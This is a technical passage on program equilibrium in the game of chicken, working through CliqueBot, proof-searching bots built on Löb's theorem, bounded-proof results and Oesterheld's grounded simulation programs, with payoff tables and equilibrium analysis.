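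In one of their examples, payoffs halve with every second of computing. Suppose each author's payoff in chicken also halved with every second their own program ran. If two CliqueBots took s seconds to compare their texts, each author would get 3/2^s. An author who switched to SwerveBot would get the full payoff of 1, because SwerveBot moves immediately. Mutual swerving would therefore survive if the comparison took less than about 1.6 seconds, the time 3 takes to shrink to 1. CliqueBot should easily meet this limit because comparing two texts is quick, but a program that searches through many possible proofs might well exceed it.

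### How large the threat must be

CliqueBot always dares against a program whose text differs from its own, but it could support mutual swerving by daring less often. Suppose both players submit a program that swerves against its copy and dares with probability c against everything else. A player who switches to DareBot averages 4(1 − c), because DareBot earns 4 when the other program swerves and 0 when it dares. A player who switches to SwerveBot averages 3 − 2c.

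| Probability of daring (c) | DareBot earns | SwerveBot earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Swerving never earns more than 3, so an author can gain only by switching to a program that dares. Daring earns 4(1 − c) on average, which is at most 3 when c is at least one quarter, so the equilibrium holds in that case. Randomising between swerving and daring does not help, because its payoff is an average of the two. When c is exactly one quarter, DareBot earns 3, the same as staying, so an author who wants the other to lose by switching must set c slightly higher.

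By the bound on responsive programs, both authors can average 3 in equilibrium only if each program dares against DareBot at least one time in four. This holds however the programs choose their moves.

In general, the threat's minimum probability is the gain from daring instead of swerving against a swerver, divided by the difference between the payoff from daring against a swerver and the payoff from a crash. Here it is (4 − 3)/(4 − 0), or one quarter. In hawk-dove, with a resource worth V and an injury costing C, the fraction becomes V/(V + C), so the minimum falls as C increases. With V = 4, it is one third when C = 8 and one tenth when C = 36.

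The lower an author's target payoff, the more often the other author's program must dare against a different text. For Row to average 3.5 and Column 2, Column's program must dare at least one time in eight, and Row's at least half the time. If an author's target is only 1, the other program must always dare, because otherwise the first author could earn more by switching programs.

### Two programs that differ by a comment

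If one author adds a comment to CliqueBot and the other submits the original, the two texts differ, even though the computer ignores comments. Each program finds a mismatch and dares, and both authors earn 0. Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces are enough to cause this.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two such programs, one in C++ and one in Python, that defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooper and colleagues imagine the same result when someone from a different community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, and they call equilibria of this kind "extremely fragile". Removing spaces and comments before the comparison would fix the simplest cases, but renaming a variable or reordering two steps would still produce a mismatch. Rival groups might also write different programs on purpose because they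 disagree about which outcome is fair.

Two programs' failure to recognise each other does more harm in chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both programs defect, and their authors get what they would have got in the ordinary game anyway. In chicken the result is a crash, and both authors earn less than the 1 that SwerveBot would have guaranteed.

A weaker threat reduces the damage when two versions of the same program fail to recognise each other. If each dares with probability c against any text but its own, their average payoff is 3 − c − 2c². This is 0 at c = 1 and 2.625 at c = 0.25, where they crash only one time in sixteen. At c = 0.3 they still average 2.52, and DareBot earns 2.8 against either version, less than the 3 from mutual swerving, so switching to DareBot is a definite loss.

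A better test would check whether the opponent behaves in the same way, whatever its text. However, as Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) explain in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. They instead let each player set a condition on the other's move, such as "I will swerve if and only if you swerve". An outcome is *coherent* if every player's move agrees with that player's condition. Two players who word the same condition differently can therefore still both swerve.

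In chicken, a matching player swerves if and only if the opponent swerves, and a responsive player swerves if and only if the opponent does not.

| Players | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|
| Matching and matching | Both swerve, or both dare |
| Responsive and responsive | Either one dares and the other swerves |
| Matching and responsive | None |
| Matching and always dare | Both dare |

Van der Hoek and colleagues find the same pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two matching players may both cooperate or both defect. They regard it as natural that some pairs have several coherent outcomes and others none, and compare this with games that have several Nash equilibria. They prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome if no decision depends on itself through a circle of conditions, but two matching players' decisions do depend on themselves in this way. Checking a proposed outcome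 is quick, but finding out whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

A program game needs exactly one outcome for each pair of programs, so the programs' authors would have to agree on a further rule. Bastianello and Ismail supply one for strategies that respond to the opponent's move. If one coherent outcome is at least as good for both players as every other, the players get that outcome. Otherwise they are in disagreement, and each receives the worst payoff in the game.

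Under this rule, two matching players in chicken both swerve and earn 3. If one of them switches to always daring, the only coherent outcome is a crash. If one becomes responsive, there is no coherent outcome and both get 0. Switching to always swerving still earns 3. Neither player can gain by changing, so mutual swerving is an equilibrium even though the players don't compare texts. But this result depends on everyone accepting the rule for choosing among coherent outcomes. Without it, a crash is just as consistent with the two players' conditions as mutual swerving. FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent swerves, needs no such rule because its code alone determines its move.

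## Programs that search for proofs about each other

FairBot, CautiousBot and BoldBot each choose a move based on what they can prove about the opponent's move. The search for a proof either succeeds or fails, and the code specifies a move for each case. Each program therefore has a definite move even against a copy of itself, where a best reply is impossible.

Write □φ for "it is provable that φ". The three programs then follow these rules:

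- FairBot swerves if and only if □(the opponent swerves).
- CautiousBot dares if and only if □(the opponent swerves).
- BoldBot swerves if and only if □(the opponent dares).

The statement in brackets is about the opponent's move when it reads this program's code. CautiousBot and BoldBot both make the best reply to any move they can prove the opponent will make. They differ only when they find no proof, in which case CautiousBot swerves and BoldBot dares.

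Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call programs of this kind modal agents, after modal logic, which studies operators such as □. A modal agent's move depends only on which statements about its opponent's behaviour are provable. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition to any finite game by giving the program one formula for each move and requiring exactly one to hold.

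A program that searches through all possible proofs never finishes if the one it needs doesn't exist. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online explainer, avoids this problem by giving the programs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a computation would ever stop. The results below assume such unlimited searches until the discussion turns to proofs of limited length.

### Löb's theorem

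Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard list of axioms about the natural numbers, covering addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Programs and proofs are texts, and we can encode any text as a number, so PA can express statements about what a program does and whether a proof exists. □φ is the statement that some number encodes a proof of φ from the axioms of PA.

Mathematicians generally accept that PA is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, so □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") is true for every φ. But Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ.

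The theorem follows from a famous result of Kurt Gödel, that no consistent system containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ.
2. Add "φ is false" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system now proves that PA has no proof of φ, since such a proof would make φ true.
3. If PA has no proof of φ, the new axiom cannot lead to a contradiction, because deriving a contradiction from "φ is false" amounts to proving φ. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
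4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Adding "φ is false" to PA therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that PA proves φ.

In FairBot's case, φ is the statement "FairBot swerves against its copy". FairBot swerves if there is a proof that its opponent swerves, and here the opponent is the same program. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem it also proves φ. Each copy finds the proof and swerves, and both authors earn 3. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft.

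Two players who match each other's moves could consistently both swerve or both dare. Two copies of FairBot both swerve, because FairBot needs a proof to swerve but not to dare. The opposite rule is to swerve unless there is a proof that the opponent dares. Critch and colleagues call the Prisoner's Dilemma version of this program CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", and this section uses the name CupodBot for both games. If φ is "CupodBot dares against its copy", the program's code again gives □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem again gives φ. The two copies therefore crash, even though each swerves by default.

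Two FairBots can swerve against each other even if their code differs. Let A be the statement that the first swerves against the second, and B the statement that the second swerves against the first.

1. The two programs' code gives □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", and both programs swerve.

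The comment that made two CliqueBots crash therefore does not make two FairBots crash. Barasz and colleagues add that the two FairBots may use different axioms, provided that both can prove every theorem of some common system strong enough for this argument. Even systems that contradict each other can meet this condition.

### Working out a match by ranks

Writing a new proof for every pair of programs would be slow. A simpler method works through numbered ranks, starting from 0.

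- At rank 0, every claim of the form □φ counts as true.
- At rank k, □φ counts as true if φ held at every rank below k.
- At each rank, the programs' rules turn these claims into moves.
- The moves that eventually stop changing are the real ones.

The moves must eventually stop changing because each □ claim can switch only once, from true to false. If φ fails at some rank, □φ is false at every higher rank. For the programs defined so far, once two consecutive ranks give the same moves, no later rank can change them, because any claim that was true under those moves at the first rank is also true at the second.

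The method is based on Kripke frames, named after the logician Saul Kripke. A Kripke frame is a set of possible worlds, some of which can "see" others, and □φ holds in a world if φ holds in every world that it sees. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, an online tutorial, compares the method to using truth tables instead of writing proofs. For provability, one can arrange the worlds in a chain in which each sees all those below it. The bottom world sees none, so every □ claim holds there, even □(0 = 1). It represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. In reality PA is consistent, so □φ is true only if φ holds in every world in the chain, and the moves that stop changing as one goes up the chain are the ones the programs actually make.

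Arbital cites a theorem by Robert Solovay that lets us read the box in this logic as "provable in PA". Barasz and colleagues also prove that any two modal agents have exactly one pair of moves consistent with their formulas, so the program game needs no extra rule for choosing among outcomes. Two members of their group wrote software that checked the paper's results.

### Three matches in full

When CautiousBot meets its copy, each dares if and only if □(the copy swerves).

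| Rank | □(the copy swerves) | Both programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | dare |
| 1 | false | swerve |
| 2 | false | swerve |

At rank 0 the claim counts as true by definition, so both programs dare. At every later rank it is false because the copy dared at rank 0, so both swerve. Both therefore swerve in the actual game, and each author earns 3.

Against a copy of itself, CautiousBot misses the chance to earn 4 because it cannot prove that the copy swerves, although the copy does. If there were a proof, the copy would find it too and dare, which would make the proven statement false. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, which calls the same program ContrarianBot, describes the statement as true but unprovable. The statement is a version of Gödel's sentence, which asserts that it has no proof.

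BoldBot swerves if and only if □(the opponent dares), which gives the opposite moves against a copy.

| Rank | □(the copy dares) | Both programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | swerve |
| 1 | false | dare |
| 2 | false | dare |

The programs crash and each author earns 0. Each would have swerved if it had proved that the other dares, but such a proof would have made its own conclusion false, so none exists.

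CautiousBot and BoldBot can each have a proof about the other.

| Rank | □(BoldBot swerves) | CautiousBot | □(CautiousBot dares) | BoldBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | dares | true | swerves |
| 1 | true | dares | true | swerves |

At rank 0, CautiousBot dares and BoldBot swerves. These are the moves that the two programs search for proofs of, so they make the same moves at rank 1 and every later rank. CautiousBot's author gets a payoff of 4 and BoldBot's gets 1. As with two FairBots, a proof that the programs make these moves would cause them to make them, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

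BoldBot loses to CautiousBot because each program finds its proof, and finding it makes CautiousBot dare and BoldBot swerve. Without a proof, BoldBot would dare by default and CautiousBot would swerve.

### Five programs in one table

The same method settles every match among DareBot, SwerveBot and the three proof-searching programs. The table shows the row author's payoff.

| | DareBot | SwerveBot | CautiousBot | BoldBot | FairBot |
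|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DareBot** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **SwerveBot** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **CautiousBot** | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **BoldBot** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

FairBot's match with CautiousBot takes longest to settle. At rank 0 FairBot swerves and CautiousBot dares. At rank 1 FairBot dares because CautiousBot dared at rank 0, and CautiousBot dares again because FairBot swerved at rank 0. At rank 2 CautiousBot swerves because FairBot dared at rank 1, and FairBot dares again. Nothing changes after that, so FairBot's author earns 4 and CautiousBot's earns 1.

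If neither author randomises, the table has four equilibria, not counting those with the authors' roles reversed. DareBot is in equilibrium with SwerveBot, CautiousBot and BoldBot, all of which yield to it, and FairBot is in equilibrium with itself. The responsive programs earn 1 in every equilibrium where they appear, as the argument about DareBot implies.

The FairBot equilibrium holds even if authors can submit programs other than the five. FairBot swerves only after proving that its opponent swerves, and PA is sound, so it never swerves against a program that dares. Whatever program the other author submits, they earn 3 if both programs swerve and at most 1 if FairBot dares. Two CliqueBots are stable for the same reason, but FairBot also swerves against SwerveBot and against FairBots written by other people.

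As with CliqueBot, the drawback is that FairBot crashes into some opponents. It crashes into DareBot, and also into BoldBot, which would swerve if it could prove that FairBot dares. FairBot does dare, but only because its own search for a proof fails. To prove that FairBot dares, PA would have to prove that some statement has no proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA would thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

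### Reasoning with more axioms

PA cannot prove that PA is consistent. Adding that statement as an axiom gives PA+1, adding the axiom that PA+1 is consistent gives PA+2, and so on. The extra axioms let a program prove that certain searches fail.

To cover these systems, the rank method has to count "provable in PA+n" as true at rank k if the content held at every rank from n to k − 1, or if there are no such ranks. For example, PA+1 can ignore rank 0 because it denies that PA is inconsistent, a claim that counts as true only at that rank. With stronger systems, the moves may repeat for several ranks before they change, so one has to go beyond rank n before stopping.

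Here is the match between two CautiousBots, one using PA+1 and the other using PA.

| Rank | CautiousBot with PA+1 | CautiousBot with PA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dares | dares |
| 1 | dares | swerves |
| 2 | dares | swerves |

At rank 1 the weaker program finds that its opponent dared at rank 0, so it swerves from then on. The stronger program ignores rank 0 and checks only ranks where its opponent swerves, so it dares and its author earns 4. The same happens whenever one CautiousBot uses a higher n than the other.

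One can reach this result without ranks. Suppose PA proved that the stronger CautiousBot swerves. That program swerves only if some statement is unprovable in PA+1, so PA would also prove that PA+1, and hence PA, is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that the weaker CautiousBot finds no proof and swerves. The stronger CautiousBot finds this proof and dares.

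For two BoldBots, every move in the table is reversed. The BoldBot with PA+1 swerves at every rank, and the BoldBot with PA swerves at rank 0 and dares afterwards. The weaker program wins because it cannot prove anything about its opponent and so dares by default. The stronger program has the axioms needed to prove that the weaker one will dare, and BoldBot responds to that proof by swerving. This is another case in which a player loses because of its foresight, much as in Brams's paradox of omniscience.

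A commenter on *Modal Chicken* found both results, deriving the one about BoldBots from the one about CautiousBots, but later doubted the proof for CautiousBots. That proof assumed that, for any m below n, PA+n has an axiom stating that everything PA+m proves is true. The systems in the post have only consistency axioms, which are weaker but still enough to prove the result.

If the authors could submit only CautiousBots, each would want more axioms than the other, and there would be no equilibrium without randomising, because there is no largest n. If they could submit only BoldBots, an author who used plain PA would earn 4 against any stronger system, and the other author could do no better than to use a stronger system, earning 1 instead of 0. Neither contest matters if the authors can also submit DareBot, because all these programs yield to it.

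Extra axioms can also help a program that doesn't yield. FairBot earns only 3 against SwerveBot, where daring would earn 4. In chicken, Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot swerves if PA proves that its opponent swerves against it and PA+1 proves that its opponent dares against DareBot, and it dares otherwise. SwerveBot swerves against DareBot, so PrudentBot dares against SwerveBot and earns 4. FairBot and a copy of PrudentBot meet both conditions, so PrudentBot swerves against each of them. The second condition needs PA+1 because these programs dare against DareBot only when their search for a proof fails, and PA alone cannot prove that it fails.

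The test has to involve another program, such as DareBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent considers only its opponent's move against itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. The result doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it also holds in chicken. If such an agent provably swerves against FairBot, FairBot provably swerves in return, and the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from SwerveBot. PrudentBot still crashes into DareBot and, as the ranks show, into BoldBot.

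### A false theorem about chicken

*Modal Chicken* is presented as a first attempt at the technical side of this research, and it ends with the caveat that everything in it might be nonsense. A commenter pointed out that no modal agent can have the rule behind CarefulBot, because the rule refers directly to the opponent's move instead of to what is provable about that move.

The post's formula for CarefulBot made it swerve only if it could prove that the opponent dares. This is BoldBot's rule, and BoldBot crashes into a copy of itself.

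The post's first theorem nevertheless stated that CarefulBot swerves against itself, and the proof went roughly as follows.

1. Suppose CarefulBot dares against its copy.
2. Then it is provable that it dares.
3. CarefulBot swerves when it can prove that its opponent dares, so it swerves, which contradicts the assumption.

Step 2 is the mistake, because a true statement need not be provable. A commenter pointed out this error and showed that the conclusion had to be wrong. If CarefulBot swerved against its copy, it would have found a proof that the copy dares, and PA would have proved something false.

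In the comments, one commenter suggested a version that swerves unless it can prove that the opponent swerves. This version is CautiousBot. Another commenter proposed keeping the name CarefulBot for it and calling the original formula BoldBot. With this change, the post's claim that CarefulBot swerves against itself is correct, but the post's proof of it is still wrong.

The post defined its more ambitious program, AstuteBot, less clearly. A commenter found that the description in words and the formal version meant different things. AstuteBot can instead be defined to dare if and only if PA+1 proves "if it is provable that AstuteBot dares, then the opponent swerves". The rank method gives this program all the moves that the post claimed for AstuteBot.

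### Proofs of limited length

A program that has to finish can search only for proofs up to some length k. Critch and colleagues write their programs this way, and show in the Prisoner's Dilemma how a limit that is too small changes the result. With k = 10, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof that the opponent defects fits in ten characters. With k = 1 billion, about 200,000 pages of text, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

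In chicken, a program with a very small limit on proof length makes the same move against every opponent. Under Duclaux and colleagues' measure of length, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, so a search always fails if its limit is smaller than the statement's length. CautiousBot then always swerves, like SwerveBot, while BoldBot and FairBot always dare, like DareBot.

A small limit therefore reverses the outcome between CautiousBot and BoldBot. If neither can find a proof, BoldBot dares, CautiousBot swerves, and BoldBot's author earns 4. If both limits are large enough, CautiousBot dares and BoldBot swerves. BoldBot's author also wins by setting a limit of ten characters when CautiousBot's limit is a billion, because BoldBot then dares and CautiousBot cannot prove the false statement that BoldBot swerves. A longer search could only lead BoldBot to swerve.

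To swerve against its copy, FairBot needs a proof-length limit large enough for a bounded version of Löb's theorem to apply. Suppose φ[k] is a statement that depends on k, and the proof system can show, for all large k, that if φ[k] has a proof of length at most k, then φ[k] is true. By the theorem, φ[k] then has a proof of length at most k for every k above some threshold. If φ[k] is the statement "FairBot with limit k swerves against its copy", both copies find the proof once k is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues note that their argument shows that a threshold exists without calculating it.

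The bounded theorem requires the proof system to check its own proofs without the checks becoming too long. Critch and colleagues assume that the length of a check grows in proportion to the length of the proof being checked. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough. The argument only requires checking proofs much shorter than k, so even these longer checks fit within the limit.

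Other results hold at every limit. FairBot never yields, however short its search, because any proof it finds is sound. With the same limit, two CautiousBots always swerve and two BoldBots always crash. In both cases, a proof would cause both programs to make the move the proof rules out, so no proof of any length exists.

Two results in the five-program table are less certain when the programs have the same limit k. When FairBot plays CautiousBot, the result depends on whether FairBot can prove that CautiousBot swerves. CautiousBot swerves because its own search fails, and a proof that a search failed may be longer than that search's limit. If FairBot finds a proof within k, both swerve and earn 3. Otherwise FairBot dares and earns 4, while CautiousBot earns 1. When FairBot plays BoldBot, the result depends in the same way on whether BoldBot can prove that FairBot dares. If it can, BoldBot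 swerves and FairBot earns 4. Otherwise they crash.

Duclaux and colleagues trace such cases to the open question in logic of how long a proof must be to show that no proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction. Such a proof always exists, and its length is at least n raised to some small positive power, but nobody knows whether a length of about n is enough. The answer doesn't affect which pairs of the five programs are equilibria. Even if both uncertain matches went the other way, DareBot would still earn 4 against CautiousBot, compared with FairBot's 3, and BoldBot would earn 1 against FairBot, less than the 3 that a second FairBot earns.

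### Machine-checked matches, scored for chicken

Self-referential proofs are easy to get wrong, as *Modal Chicken* shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote theirs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but because of these checks, the result does not depend on trusting the models. The researchers settle 69 of the 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program's match with its copy, and reduce the other nine to cases of the open question about proof length.

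Their work concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the programs never refer to payoffs, so they make the same moves in any game with two moves, and one can apply chicken's payoffs to the results. FairBot appears as DupocBot. The table shows the row author's payoffs for five of the twelve programs, with limits large enough for the results to hold. DBot dares if its opponent would swerve against DareBot, and otherwise swerves.

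| | DareBot | SwerveBot | DBot | CupodBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DareBot** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **SwerveBot** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **DBot** | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1* |
| **CupodBot** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 0 | 3 | 4* | 4 | 3 |

The result of the starred match depends on the open question, and both authors would earn 3 if the answer went the other way. Either way, the equilibria without randomising are DareBot with SwerveBot, DareBot with DBot, and FairBot with FairBot. Adding the other programs from the main set of eight that Duclaux and colleagues study leaves the same three equilibria.

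Critch and colleagues posed CupodBot's match with FairBot as an open problem, and Duclaux and colleagues solved it using a symmetry between the two programs. Exchanging the two moves throughout FairBot's code gives CupodBot's code. Exchanging them throughout a valid proof also gives a valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always make opposite moves against each other. FairBot never yields to a program that dares, so FairBot dares and CupodBot yields. In chicken, this earns FairBot's author 4.

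CautiousBot and BoldBot are not among the twelve, but they are also mirror images. The theorem therefore shows that one dares and the other swerves whenever they use the same limit. BoldBot dares when the limit is tiny, and CautiousBot dares when it is large.

DBot runs its opponent's code to find out what the opponent would do against DareBot, so it needs no proofs. When DBot plays a copy of itself, both dare and crash, because each finds that the other would yield to DareBot.

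## Programs that run each other's code

DBot runs its opponent's code against DareBot, and it never gets stuck because DareBot runs nothing. Simulating how an opponent will move in the match itself is harder. A program could run the opponent's code against its own and copy the resulting move. It would dare against DareBot and swerve against SwerveBot. But if it played a copy of itself, each run would start another and wait for that run's move, so none would ever produce a move.

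A time limit does not solve the problem. Suppose each program stops running its opponent's code after ten seconds and plays a fixed fallback move instead. When two copies meet, the outermost run started first, so it reaches its limit first, and both copies play the fallback. If the fallback is to dare, the copies crash. If it is to swerve, another author can submit a program that waits eleven seconds and then dares, which earns 4.

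In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, points out that the copying program would work if one author submitted it first and the other could then reply. In chicken, the second author would earn 3 by submitting SwerveBot and 0 by submitting DareBot. When both authors submit at once, both may choose the copying program, in which case neither program finishes.

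Oesterheld's remedy, from *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is a small chance of not looking. A grounded program works as follows:

1. With a small probability e, it makes a fixed move without running anything.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's code against its own and responds to the resulting move by a fixed rule.

When two grounded programs meet, each run has a chance e of ending the chain. The probability that the chain is still going after n further runs is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The average number of further runs is (1 − e)/e, so a smaller e means longer chains on average. With e = 0.1, the average is nine, and only about one chain in 200 has more than 50 further runs.

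Filan finds this wasteful because the programs call each other repeatedly without gaining new information. Oesterheld replies that a program could recognise another grounded program, draw the length of the chain at random and compute the result directly.

### Tit for tat in a single move

Oesterheld compares his program with tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A grounded program can follow the same rule without playing any rounds. The innermost run, which chooses its move without running the other program, corresponds to the first round. The run that started it corresponds to the second round, and the outermost run, whose move counts, corresponds to the last. The corresponding repeated game continues after each round with probability 1 − e.

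The same construction turns other strategies for repeated games into programs. Oesterheld proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies, and in the interview he gives exploitability as an example. Against an opponent that always defects, tit for tat loses only in the first round, and the grounded program likewise loses only when it acts without running the opponent's code.

A strategy carries over only if it depends solely on the opponent's last move. "Grim trigger", which punishes forever after a single defection, depends on the whole history. "Win-stay, lose-switch", which repeats or changes its own last move based on what the opponent did, depends on both players' last moves.

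### A grounded program that plays the opposite

The grounded version of CautiousBot swerves outright with probability e and otherwise plays the opposite of the opponent's simulated move. Let s be the probability that it swerves against a copy of itself. It swerves either because it does not look, or because it looks and the simulated copy dares, so

s = e + (1 − e)(1 − s), which gives s = 1/(2 − e).

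One can check this by counting runs. The innermost run swerves, the one outside it dares, and the moves alternate from there. The outermost program therefore swerves if the number of runs inside it is even, which has probability e/(1 − (1 − e)²) = 1/(2 − e).

At e = 0.1, each program swerves with probability 10/19, or about 53%. The programs draw their random numbers independently, so they both dare with probability (9/19)², about 22%, and each author averages about 2.08. As e shrinks, the result approaches the coin-tossing equilibrium of ordinary chicken, where each author averages 2.

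Grounded CautiousBot yields to DareBot for every value of e, because it swerves both when it doesn't run DareBot's code and when it runs the code and gets a dare. Like any other responsive program that yields to DareBot, it is not in equilibrium with its copy.

A grounded BoldBot instead dares outright with probability e, so it yields to DareBot only with probability 1 − e. At e = 0.1, DareBot still earns an average of 3.6 against it. When two grounded BoldBots play each other, each dares with probability 10/19, they crash about 28% of the time, and each averages about 1.92.

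### A grounded program that copies

With probability e, Grounded FairBot swerves without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. If s is the probability that it swerves against a copy of itself, then s = e + (1 − e)s. This simplifies to es = e, so s = 1 for any e above zero. The innermost run swerves, every run outside it copies that move, and each author gets a payoff of 3.

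The two programs can have different code and different values of e, because the argument depends only on how they behave. Adding a comment to one program, for example, does not affect the result. The outright move matters, however, because if both programs dared outright and otherwise copied, every chain would end in a crash.

To see whether the pair is an equilibrium, suppose one author switches to a program that dares against grounded FairBot with probability x. Grounded FairBot runs that program with fresh random numbers, and nothing in the simulated run distinguishes it from the real one. It therefore sees a dare with probability x whenever it looks, and dares with probability (1 − e)x overall. The author who switched averages

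3 + x − 2(1 − e)x − 2(1 − e)x² = 3 − (1 − 2e)x − 2(1 − e)x².

If e is at most one half, neither subtracted term is negative, so neither player can get more than 3 by switching programs, and the pair is an equilibrium. If e is greater than one half, the first term becomes a gain, which is larger than the second term when x is small enough. At e = 0.6, for example, a program that dares one time in eight averages 3.0125.

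The limit of e ≤ 1/2 is stricter than the one that DareBot alone would impose. DareBot earns 4e against grounded FairBot, which is at most 3 when e ≤ 3/4, in line with the smallest sufficient threat of one quarter. A program that dares only occasionally is harder to deter because its dares seldom coincide with grounded FairBot's, so it is usually punished by having to yield rather than by crashing. In the imagined repeated game, a single dare against tit for tat earns 1 extra in that round and loses 2 in the next, which happens with probability 1 − e. The dare gains nothing if 2(1 − e) is at least 1, which again gives e ≤ 1/2.

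A larger e shortens matches between copies of grounded FairBot but makes the program yield to DareBot more often. At e = 0.5, a match between copies needs one further run on average, and grounded FairBot yields to DareBot half the time. At e = 0.1, the match needs nine further runs on average, and the program yields to DareBot one time in ten.

The table shows the row author's average payoff at e = 0.1.

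| | DareBot | SwerveBot | Grounded CautiousBot | Grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DareBot** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| **SwerveBot** | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| **Grounded CautiousBot** | 1 | 3.9 | 2.08 | 2.16 |
| **Grounded FairBot** | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 |

If the authors do not randomise between programs, there are three equilibria, not counting role reversals: DareBot with SwerveBot, DareBot with grounded CautiousBot, and grounded FairBot with itself. Grounded FairBot earns only 3 against SwerveBot, as proof-based FairBot does. Oesterheld says in the interview that the two kinds of FairBot cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

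The limit on e depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not just their order. In hawk-dove, the total payoff is the same whether both players back down or only one does, so a program that dares with a small enough probability always gains a little against grounded FairBot. With V = 4, C = 8 and e = 0.1, the best such program dares about 3% of the time and earns less than 0.003 more than the usual 2. Two grounded FairBots are therefore never exactly in equilibrium in hawk-dove, though the gain from switching is tiny when e is small.

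### Simulating a longer history

If a grounded program ran both its opponent and itself so that it could respond to both players' last moves, each run would start two more with probability 1 − e. For small e, the runs would multiply faster than they ended. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the program would finish with probability at most e/(1 − e), or one in nine at e = 0.1. The same problem arises in games with three or more players, where a program may need to simulate several opponents.

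The solution is to control the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program gets an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first one below e. The number of entries before it, T, is the number of earlier rounds in the imagined game. If T is zero, the program chooses its move without running any programs. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on versions of the list with the first 1, 2, and so on up to T entries removed. Each shortened list leaves fewer earlier rounds to simulate, so the chain is never more than T runs deep. The resulting moves form a history, and the program can respond to all of it, for example with grim trigger.

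Many of these runs are duplicates. If e is below one half and the programs repeat every run, the expected running time is infinite, even though they are certain to finish. If they store and reuse the results, the expected time is finite and grows only polynomially as e shrinks.

The outcome can depend on whether the two programs receive the same list. Two grounded CautiousBots that share a list are always in the same round of the same imagined game, in which both swerve, then both dare, then both swerve again, so they never make different moves. At e = 0.1 they crash about 47% of the time and each author averages about 1.58, compared with 22% and 2.08 when they use separate lists.

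### Which payoffs simulation can support

Cooper and colleagues prove that grounded programs that share a list of random numbers can support any average payoffs that the players could get by randomising jointly, provided that each player gets more than their minimax value, which is 1 in chicken. This result is almost as strong as Tennenholtz's theorem. A program can still use private random numbers, but the others can detect this and treat it as a deviation.

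With separate lists, punishment and deviation are independent, and a program's author can exploit this. Suppose a program dares only when one particular number, far down its list, is below q. An opponent that simulates this program supplies its own list, and every earlier round it simulates uses the same number from that list. The dare appears in all of those rounds or in none, so the opponent detects it with probability at most q, however many rounds it simulates.

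If q is small and an author deviates from mutual swerving, their program dares against a swerver about q of the time and yields about equally often. In the payoff table used here, daring against a swerver earns 1 more than mutual swerving and yielding earns 2 less, so the deviation lowers the author's expected payoff.

Cooper and colleagues generalize this reasoning into a test. Grounded programs cannot support the target if some deviation of this kind brings a gain even when the opponent detects it as often as possible. They can support it if every such deviation brings a loss at least proportional to its frequency.

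Chicken with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 passes the test for every target that gives both authors more than 1, with daring as the punishment. If y is how often the opponent dares, an author who dares more often gains at most 1 − 2y per extra dare and loses at least 2(1 − y) through the extra punishment, so the loss is always larger than the gain. An author who swerves more often ends up with at most an average of their current payoff and 1. So for these payoffs a shared list adds nothing to what the authors can earn, except perhaps when one of them gets exactly 1.

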